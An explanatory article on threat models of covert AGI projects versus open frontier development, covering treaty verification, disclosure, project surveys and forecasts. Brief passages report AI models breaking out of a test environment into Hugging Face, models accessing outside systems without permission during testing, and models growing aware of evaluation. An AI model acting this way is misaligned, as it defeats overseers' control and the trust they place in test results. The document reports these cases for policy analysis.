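# Covert AGI development: threat models of hidden projects compared with the public pursuit of AGI

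## What it means to develop AGI covertly

Covert AGI development means building artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a project that hides its existence from those who would want to stop, regulate or match it. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across the same range. Writers on AI risk often imagine such a covert project. In some versions, a government sets up a secret laboratory modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In others, a company keeps working in a hidden data centre after a treaty has banned the work.

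Unlike covert projects, the organisations known to be trying to build AGI announce the aim, raise money for it and sell products along the way. So people who plan for AI risk may have been preparing for the wrong project.

People prepare for different dangers depending on their threat model, which is an account of who could cause a harm, by what means and under what conditions. A bank might worry about a burglar with a drill or a clerk with a password, and a thicker vault door won't stop the clerk. In AI, the equivalent choice is between preparing for a laboratory nobody has heard of and preparing for a famous company whose newest model nobody outside has seen.

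A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Training takes compute, or processing power, which in practice comes from specialised chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the average demand of eight thousand American homes. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The total depends on how long a cluster runs as well as its capacity in H100-equivalents, so a small cluster running for a year can do as much work as a large one running for a week. A rule can use either measure to set a compute threshold, the amount above which it applies.

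Verification means the methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the word more broadly to include measures that prevent cheating as well as those that detect it. Rival states need verification more than friendly ones do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust other governments to do the same, since limiting its work alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

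### Five things a project can hide

The word "secret" is imprecise because a project might hide any of at least five things: its existence, its purpose, its size, what its models can do, and how people use them.

A project is covert if its existence is secret. A government would have to hide the project from the public, rival states and, if a treaty applied, the treaty's inspectors. It might well hide it from most of its own officials too. A company would also have to hide the project from its own government, and would need investors and chip suppliers who were either unaware of it or willing to keep it secret.

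A project's leaders can also leave it in plain sight and misdescribe its purpose. A large data centre needs land, power and cooling, so people nearby will notice it. But a hall of chips looks much the same whether it is training a frontier model or answering chatbot queries. This deception is meant mainly for rival states and inspectors, who may know exactly where the building is. The local public may believe the cover story as well.

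A project's scale means its chips, money and staff. Competitors and rival states want these figures so they can keep up. Inspectors want them because a compute threshold doesn't work if a developer can report five thousand chips and run fifty thousand. The public mostly relies on what companies and journalists disclose. Chip sellers are harder to fool, at least about the chips they sold.

A developer can also hide what its models can do, though it may not fully know this itself. Scher notes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that models have become more aware of being tested, which makes their scores harder to trust. The developer still knows far more than anyone outside and can keep test results from the public, competitors and its own government. Outside evaluation requires access to the model, so it can't help against a project that nobody outside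 has heard of.

The use of a model can also be covert. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Customers and regulators see the product on sale, while staff may have a stronger model writing code or designing its own successor. A government agency could similarly buy a model openly but hide its real application from the public and rival states. Covert use would matter to inspectors enforcing limits on AI research because, as Scher points out, running a finished model takes relatively few chips. If the model is good enough at AI research, a developer can use those chips to continue work that the rules forbid.

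Hiding a project's existence from an audience also hides the other four things from that audience. But a developer can be well known and still disclose almost nothing about what its models do.

### Covert, confidential, classified, undeclared

Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" for the protection of sensitive information, especially models, data and code, against unauthorised access and above all theft. Every frontier developer has such secrets, and having them is not a sign of cheating. Baker and colleagues want verification to respect them, so that inspectors can confirm that a developer ran the required safety tests without being able to steal the model. A project is covert, rather than just confidential, when its developer also hides that it exists.

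Classification is a legal status that restricts access to information to people with clearance. A state can classify information about a programme while openly admitting that the programme exists. Scher cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons classified by default. The Manhattan Project was both classified and covert, but the current US nuclear weapons programme is only classified, because its existence is public knowledge.

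Compute can be "undeclared" only where someone has a duty to report it. Declared compute consists of the chips or data centres that their owners have reported to whoever checks compliance, and undeclared compute is whatever they have left out. Baker and colleagues divide the job of ruling out undeclared use in two. Verifiers have to account for everything that known data centres do, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations. An owner who falsifies the log of a known data centre conceals its purpose and use, while one who hides the building can conceal everything about it, including its existence. Some compute will also go undeclared without any intent to hide it, for example when a ministry breaks the rule by forgetting to report a university's cluster.

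### Four hard cases

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is about as close to a secret AGI project as a publicly known company can be. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with two partners. SSI says on its home page that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model insulates the work from short-term commercial pressure. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

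Fortune (2025) found that little was known about SSI beyond its stated aim, and The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that even investors had received only limited insight into its research. However, when Nvidia announced an investment in SSI in July 2026, it said that it had first obtained "rare access" to the company's "closely guarded research", and that its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expects to reach that increase within twelve months.

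Nvidia and SSI did not say what "ten times" was relative to, or how much was invested. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, put the investment at $5 billion. With the two earlier rounds, that makes $8 billion, but a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion. The Globes article also suggested that SSI might be about to show its first product, but no release seems to have been reported by early December 2026. FutureSearch gave a 3% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 and a 40% chance of nothing public through 2028.

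Outsiders know that SSI exists and what it is for, and they can roughly estimate its size. They don't know what its models can do or what its staff do with them. SSI is about as confidential as a company can be when it still has to raise billions of dollars, but it is not covert. The company lists offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so a regulator who wanted to inspect it would know which cities to visit.

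The second case involves a government. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI computing, announced a collaboration with the defence contractor Leidos to build a classified AI cloud for American intelligence agencies and the Department of War. The hardware would sit in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) explains that these are sealed rooms where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. The services CoreWeave listed include training and fine-tuning models, helping analysts combine intelligence from several sources, and simulating cyberattacks. CoreWeave did not give the number of chips. The announcement covers only what the companies "plan" and "intend" to do, and the amount of compute will depend on mission requirements and federal appropriations.

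The cloud is therefore classified but publicly announced. If an agency used it to train a frontier model and told nobody outside, that project would be covert even though the cloud is public knowledge. Nothing in the announcement suggests this, and the listed services are far from AGI. But the example shows that the question "does anyone know it exists?" has to specify what "it" is, because people can know about a company, a data centre or a cloud contract without knowing about a particular project inside.

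The same is largely true of a company's unreleased model. In July 2026, as 余 recounts, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had found a weakness in their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders learned of the stronger model because of the break-in. But they had known about OpenAI for years and knew it was building more powerful models, so calling the whole project covert would make the term too broad to be useful.

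If a treaty limited AI compute and a member state deliberately left a cluster unreported so that it could keep developing AGI, that would be the textbook example of a covert project. No such treaty exists yet, so this case is hypothetical.

| Case | Existence | Purpose | Scale | What the models can do | How people use them | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Public | Public | Roughly known | Secret from the public, largely from investors | Secret from the public | Confidential |
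| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud | Public | Public in outline | Not disclosed | Secret from the public and rival states | Secret beyond the listed services | Classified |
| A company's unreleased model | Company public, model often not | Public in outline | Partly known | Secret from the public and competitors | Secret from the public, often from government | Confidential |
| Unreported cluster in a treaty state | Secret from inspectors and rival states | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Undeclared; covert if a hidden project runs on it |

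### Who would break the rules

Scher instead sorts the possible violators of an international agreement by who they are, and considers three threat actors. The agreement halts the development of superintelligence and bans research likely to advance frontier AI.

One threat model is a secret state project, run by people who are highly competent at security and may have data centres that no verifier knows about. Scher calls this "a secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Another is established developers such as OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the smaller American firm Prime Intellect, which are very good at building AI, have publicly known locations and generally obey the law. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act out of ideology. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI.

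Each of these requires different work from a verifier. With OpenAI, the verifier knows whom to watch and has to agree on terms of access, such as auditors in the building, automated review of code and records on request. With a secret state project, the verifier first has to discover that the project exists. Scher judges undisclosed data centres the hardest problem in the scheme. Small researchers pose a different problem. According to work that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A lone researcher with eight chips is very unlikely to build AGI, but might find an algorithmic improvement that someone with far more chips could use.

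All three would be violating a ban, but no such ban exists. OpenAI breaks no such agreement by training a larger model today, and has no reason to hide it. How people behave while the work is legal may be a poor guide to how they would behave if it were banned, so any argument from present openness has to show why that behavior would predict what they would do under a ban.

### The openness argument

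The case against planning around hidden projects has four premises.

1. Those at the frontier announce their aim, their money and their products.
2. A serious hidden project would probably have been noticed.
3. The incentives to be public will last.
4. A project known to exist has little left to hide that matters.

If all four hold, threat models that assume hidden projects are inaccurate, and tools designed to find such projects are much less useful.

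Companies appear to pursue AGI openly. In 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI disclosed the aim, size and funding of a joint project in one press release. They planned 10 gigawatts of computing "on the path to deploying superintelligence", with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion. That is enough power for about ten million H100 chips. Even SSI, which has no product to sell, names its investors.

A list of frontier projects can include only those its compilers have heard of, so the fact that the listed projects are public is little evidence that no hidden ones exist. The case against hidden projects therefore rests on the claim that one would have been noticed, which depends on how large a serious project must be and how hard anyone is looking. The lack of any sign of a hidden project is decent evidence that none exists if AGI takes thousands of specialists and enough chips to use a power station's output,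 but much weaker evidence if a few hundred people and a modest cluster would be enough.

The argument that there is no hidden project applies to the future only if developers still have reasons to work publicly. Companies are public partly because they need investors, customers and recruits. A government can fund a project from taxes and order its staff to keep quiet, and a ban on AGI development would give companies a reason to hide too. Even if there is no hidden project now, a treaty imposing such a ban could lead to one.

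The last premise concerns the four things a project can hide besides its existence. It is the boldest of the four premises, and SSI is already a difficult case for it, because almost everyone knows the company exists but few people know what it has built. Whether that ignorance matters depends on how much harm could come from a model that outsiders have not tested, or from a use they have not heard about. If it matters a great deal, the hidden laboratory could still be the wrong thing to worry about, but the reason for relaxing about famous companies would no longer hold, and some tools meant for finding secrets would be worth keeping and using on those companies.

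The step from "fits badly" to "loses value" also needs care. Of the 28 verification mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, only eight are meant to find or prevent covert projects. Seventeen apply to declared organisations or declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Even the eight would have some use if hidden projects were rare. For example, an employee of a well-known company can use a whistleblower channel as readily as an employee of a secret one. The argument applies most strongly to tools used only to find unknown sites and people, but even then a government might reasonably pay to search for a project it thinks unlikely if missing it would be bad enough.

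## How openly AGI is pursued, and why

In its 2018 Charter, published four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also correctly predicted that it would need "substantial resources" and that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

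OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement several times, and Willison (2026) tracked the changes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. By 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to one sentence, which no longer mentioned safety but still included the goal of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

At Meta, a private statement about superintelligence closely matches a public one. In a June 2025 internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". A month later, he wrote in an open letter that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If Meta had been telling its staff one thing and the public another, the memo would have been a likely place for it to show. The match is only modest evidence of openness, though, because executives know that memos leak.

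Anthropic describes its goal in grander and vaguer terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and has written about "powerful AI" instead. In its stock-market prospectus, the company says it wants to "bring forth an age of miracles", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

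The Chinese technology group Alibaba has been very direct about its pursuit of AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in Hangzhou in September 2025 that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would carry on past it to artificial superintelligence. His roadmap, as TechNode (2025) summarised it, runs from general intelligence to autonomous action and then to systems that improve themselves. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) records that Alibaba's research arm had already announced a model in 2021 with the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model.

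The other large developers have stated their aims less formally. Researchers at Google DeepMind have published papers on how to define AGI and how to make it safe. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, have named AGI as their goal in interviews. Elon Musk's xAI set out in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, a goal so vague that it is hard to hold the company to it.

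These companies don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Wu has described its goal as freeing people from 80% of routine work, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, which is a lower bar than OpenAI's. But you could identify most of the organisations trying to build AI at the human level or beyond from speeches and press releases.

### The money, and what a listing brings into the open

Spending is better evidence of what a company is doing than a charter, which anyone can write. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised another $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That exceeded the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI.

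Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. It also reported a half-year loss of $80.7 billion, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that had risen in value, and that the operating loss was only $693 million. The company's promise to spend roughly $800 billion on compute is more telling than the loss. Its cash in October and the proceeds of the listing together cover a little over a quarter of that commitment.

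OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Investors have been willing to fill the $21 billion gap. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026, and the small reference site youraireference.pages.dev (2026) says OpenAI raised $122 billion in March.

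Even very profitable companies are looking for outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Alibaba's capital spending reached about 67.7 billion yuan (over $9 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, up 75% from a year earlier, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Wu wants Alibaba's cloud business to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

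A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. It must describe its business, provide audited accounts, set out the main risks to investors, name its largest shareholders and attach its important contracts. It may submit drafts confidentially at first. But it has to make the filing and those drafts public at least 15 days before it starts a road show to pitch to investors, as *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) explains. Once the shares trade, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports, and misleading investors in any of them can lead to lawsuits or prosecution.

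In practice, the confidential stage was only partly confidential. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June, the day it submitted it, and parts of its finances leaked before the public filing in October. OpenAI disclosed its own draft a week later, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). OpenAI's public filing may be some way off, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its expected listing in 2027.

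Anthropic had to reveal some information that goes well beyond its accounts. Its top five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It also disclosed incidents in which its model got into real outside systems without permission during security testing. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) highlights the company's warning that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

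These rules exist to protect investors, though, who mostly want to know whether they will get their money back. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. A developer doesn't have to publish test results for an unreleased model unless leaving them out would mislead investors. It can also black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts it attaches. Google and Meta have been listed for years, yet shareholders see the cost of their AI laboratories mainly as part of a much larger business. So a listing makes it very hard to hide that a project exists or roughly what it costs, but reveals much less about what it has built.

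### Why publicity pays

A frontier project needs capital, staff, customers, electricity and permits, and each is generally easier to get in public. This makes it harder for a developer to keep quiet until it has something finished.

Capital comes first because it pays for everything else. A private company can raise a few billion dollars from backers who agree to ask few questions, as SSI did. The next hundred billion has to come from a much wider group of investors, who won't buy shares in a company they have never heard of. They also want a reason to pay a high price. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, about thirty times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for what its AI might become.

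Companies announce AGI in particular, rather than just saying they sell software, partly because such a large goal helps them sell. At Alibaba's 2026 conference, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and asked the audience to imagine that volume growing to 1,000 times human capacity. 李 (2026), who covered the speech in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, observed that by Wu's arithmetic this growth was roughly the future market for the whole AI industry.

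Openness also helps with recruiting. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and it warned investors that many had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to it. A secret project can offer high pay and interesting problems, but it can't advertise its mission, and its researchers have to accept that outsiders may never learn what they did.

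Customers bring in revenue, but only if they know there is something to buy. Selling exposes a developer to its competitors. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users. In return, a developer learns where its models fail. Wu's version of recursive self-improvement begins with a model finding its own weaknesses in real-world feedback, and a model that nobody outside the developer could use would get far less of that feedback.

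Electricity and permits fit the pattern least well. OpenAI wants to build a $20 billion data-centre campus, Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia, which would need 3.2 gigawatts, about as much as two and a half million American homes. The power company has to know about a site like that to connect it to the grid, and local officials have to approve the building. Yet three residents have sued, alleging that planning decisions went ahead without adequate public scrutiny, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026). *Zuckerberg says AI is "for everyone." So why the secrecy?* (Galbraith, 2026) argues more broadly that Meta and other large AI companies talk about open access while making their biggest deals out of public view.

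Developers have good commercial reasons to stay quiet at this stage. Landowners ask for more money when they learn that a trillion-dollar company is buying, and neighbours who hear early have time to organise opposition.

If the Georgia residents are right, the project was kept secret from them, but only temporarily. County officials knew about it, and by November 2026 a newspaper could report the operator, site, price and power demand, so it wasn't a covert project in any useful sense. But it does suggest that a local government may help keep a very large building secret for a while, and a developer with something worse to hide would want the same help.

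### Who could do without it

A state that fully funded its own project would avoid most of these pressures. It wouldn't need investors or paying customers. It could build on military land, exempt the site from ordinary planning rules and direct a utility to supply the power. Recruiting staff secretly would be harder, because many of the people it would want already work for famous companies, where colleagues would notice if many of them left.

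A rich private owner can remove some of the pressure to publicize an AGI project. DeepSeek started with profits from its founder's hedge fund, so it didn't need to pitch to outside investors at first. SSI has operated without customers. Both are famous anyway, and even SSI let Nvidia see some of its research before Nvidia invested.

The mechanism would also weaken if frontier work became much cheaper. According to 李, the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash model cuts training costs by nearly 90%. If similar savings lowered the cost of AGI to a few hundred million dollars, one discreet backer could pay for it. So far the savings have gone into bigger models. Alibaba is training Qwen 4 and plans later versions with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its capital spending is still rising.

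Automation could reduce the need for staff too. Alibaba reported that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. It completed 33 cycles, and an updated version of the model rose from 40 to 45 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. These figures come from Alibaba's own press release, reposted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). The gain was modest, and people had already built the model that did the work, but each research job that a model takes over leaves one fewer person to recruit and keep quiet. Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, also leads toward models taking over research work. If the plan works, part of the reason for being public will disappear, largely because of the companies that are most public now.

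Developing frontier AI currently costs so much that even Google wants outside money. This is a good reason to expect frontier companies to keep pursuing AGI openly for the next few years, but it doesn't apply to governments.

### Counting AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. The first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017), found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were academic or corporate, and most published open-source code. Almost all, including all of the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country.

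Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They began with the 2017 list and went through three more years of the field's specialist journal and conference papers. They ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar, Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (a code-sharing site), and followed up suggestions from readers. For each project they recorded the type of institution, whether it published its code, any military connections, the country, the stated goal, its engagement with safety, and its size.

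A 2020 survey found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. About half were in private corporations, with academic institutions the next most common, and about half published open-source code. Only nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss academic projects that were trying to simulate the brain. That list is now dated, because putting a brain simulation in Lausanne in the same class as OpenAI was reasonable in 2020 but would not be today.

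Fitzgerald and colleagues used better search methods to recount the projects that had been active in 2017, and found 70 where Baum had found 45. The first survey had therefore missed at least 25 projects, more than a third of the revised total, even though they had left public traces. If a careful search can miss that many projects that weren't hiding, its failure to find hidden ones is very weak evidence that none exist.

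Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 AGI projects a lower bound and note that they searched mainly in English and only in openly published material. They found no large government AGI projects and inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage at the time, though their method could not have detected a secret programme.

The count can also be too high. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, and listed them in a separate appendix. Some may have been sincere but had no budget. Others presumably hoped the term would attract money or recruits, and the rewards for using it have grown enormously since 2020. A company needs little more than a website to call itself an AGI laboratory. Public claims therefore don't reliably identify serious developers, and a regulator deciding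 whom to watch would do better to start from spending and compute.

A project's stated goals can be misleading even when its work is real. Few of the corporate projects in the 2020 survey said they were seeking profit, and Fitzgerald and colleagues sensibly did not take this at face value.

Counts of AGI projects depend a lot on where people look. In July 2022, Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched Chinese-language sources and described work at some 30 Chinese organisations that they considered relevant to general AI. An earlier, broader count by Fitzgerald and colleagues had found five projects based in China. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Hannas and colleagues used a looser definition that included brain-inspired AI and devices that connect brains to computers. Searching in Chinese probably accounts for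 some of the difference too.

Hannas and colleagues chose organisations partly by their published research and declarations of intent. They conceded they might have missed a breakthrough "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

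## Could a government already be running a secret AGI project?

A government is the most likely owner of a secret AGI project because it doesn't need publicity the way a company does and can jail staff who talk. There is less evidence than there seems to be for the second premise of the openness argument, that outsiders would probably have noticed such a project by now.

### Who proposes a secret project, and who fears one

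The best-known account of a state AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "IV. The Project", part of his June 2024 online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have one by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, AI models start to do frightening things, such as helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems, and officials conclude that AI will decide wars. The leading laboratories then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location. Aschenbrenner presents this as a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

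He wants a classified project, with researchers working in sealed rooms under constant monitoring and data centres cut off from outside networks. But the public would know the project existed, because Congress can't spend trillions of dollars unnoticed and a merger of the most famous AI companies would be hard to keep out of the news.

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, part of its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of the supplier's queue. The commissioners wanted the Manhattan Project's urgency but did not propose its secrecy.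 They published the proposal, and contracts that large would show up in the accounts of any listed company that won one.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) looked most closely at whether such a project could be hidden. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers, special-forces operators and data-centre builders. They then planned a heavily guarded American project that would also work to slow down China's, and blacked out many of the details before publishing. Everyone they asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to conceal from adversaries. Spreading the computers over several campuses wouldn't help, because the links between campuses would be too vulnerable, according to intelligence specialists. They therefore assume that China would know about the project from the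 start. They would still hide what they could, and they recommend remote sites partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal sensitive details.

They fear a Chinese national project, and much of their evidence for it is public. They cite China's announcement of a trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion by purchasing power, and press reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports.

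Chinese officials and researchers have also been open about wanting to build AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, traces AGI in state planning back to a 2017 document. The Chinese military's official newspaper published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025). According to Georgetown's CSET, the head of a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing compared the project's importance to "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a CSET study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, found enough relevant work to conclude that China's stated interest in general AI was genuine. Since the goal is already public, a secret Chinese project would be hiding its site, size or progress.

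### One chance in three that Washington leads

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely a government-led project was. The question assumed that AI that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, judges could test for this speedup by blindly comparing what some teams produced in ten weeks without modern AI with what others produced in one week with the new system. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

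The participants' median estimates of the chance of government leadership averaged 34%. Policy experts gave a higher average (40%) than forecasters (28%). Everyone was very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

The organisers also showed the participants 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments, so the likelihood of a government-led AGI project depends heavily on which group AGI resembles more. Few participants changed their views as a result of the discussion.

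The participants forecast who would lead the project, not whether the public would know about it. They gave only 4 of the 34 percentage points to a government laboratory doing the work from start to finish, the arrangement closest to the hidden laboratory in the threat models. The rest went to a consortium of laboratories (14 points), a single private contractor (9), a company that the government takes over midway (4) and a company that it compels to do the work (3). Most of these arrangements start with companies that outsiders already watch.

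The participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if the government leads. Multiplying that by the 34% chance that the government leads gives about a 16% chance of the kind of project most likely to be secret. This is a forecast for the years to 2035, not an estimate of whether such a project exists today.

The participants' reasons are more informative than their numbers about whether such a project already exists. Four of them argued that government laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent, and the participants identified no government effort to catch up. Their opinion carries some weight because they had worked at places such as the CIA, the Defense Department and a national laboratory, but any participant who knew of a secret programme would have had to keep quiet about it.

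### What silence is worth

Lists of known AGI projects can't rule out secret ones, because the way someone collects a sample limits what it can include. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

The absence of any leak does tell us something, because secret projects sometimes leak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much. Let p be the chance you would have given, before looking, that a secret project exists. Let s be the chance that such a project would still be unseen today. If there is no project, assume that there is nothing to see. Then:

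Chance of a project, given silence = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose you start with a 10% estimate that a government is running a secret AGI project, and you think a large project would go undetected half the time. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 contain a secret project, and 50 of those projects go undetected. The other 900 worlds have no project to detect. That leaves 950 worlds with no sign of a project, 50 of which contain one. Seeing no sign of a project therefore lowers your estimate from 10% to about 5%.

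Now suppose the project is small enough to stay unseen 95% of the time. Then 95 of the 995 worlds with no visible sign of a project still contain one, or about 9.5%. We therefore learn almost nothing from a careful search that finds no sign of a project.

The absence of leaks is rarely conclusive, even for a large project. Someone who initially puts the probability of a secret project at 10% would need to believe that such a project had a 10-in-11 chance of being exposed by now to lower that estimate to 1%. Someone who starts at 40% and gives a large project even odds of staying hidden would still put the probability at 25%. Two people can therefore agree on how likely governments are to leak and still disagree about whether a secret project exists, because their initial estimates differed.

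Years without exposure are some evidence against a secret project. If a large project had an even chance of being exposed each year, three years without exposure would lower the 10% estimate to about 1.4%. But this applies only to projects that are at least three years old, since one that started last spring has had little time to leak.

### Secret programmes that came out

We can roughly estimate s from past secret programmes, but we can only study the ones that eventually became public, so they probably make secrecy look harder than it is.

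| Programme | Size | Hidden from the public | Who found out first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 people at its peak | 1942–1945 | Soviet intelligence, from spies inside | The US announced it after bombing Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of people | Early 1970s–1992 | British intelligence, from a defector in 1989 | Boris Yeltsin admitted it |
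| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | One reactor, built with North Korean help | About 2001–2007 | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed it, and the US later released photographs |
| British public-key cryptography | Three main inventors | 1970–1997 | No known rival | The agency that employed them disclosed it |

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a secret AGI project. Only a few members of Congress knew what its money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details after he became president. But even then, Klaus Fuchs and others inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, were passing the designs to Moscow.

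A lack of published research was itself a clue to the American atomic bomb project. From 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned for his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, as Situational Awareness recounts. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to warn him that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be harder to notice in AI because the leading companies already keep most of their advances secret.

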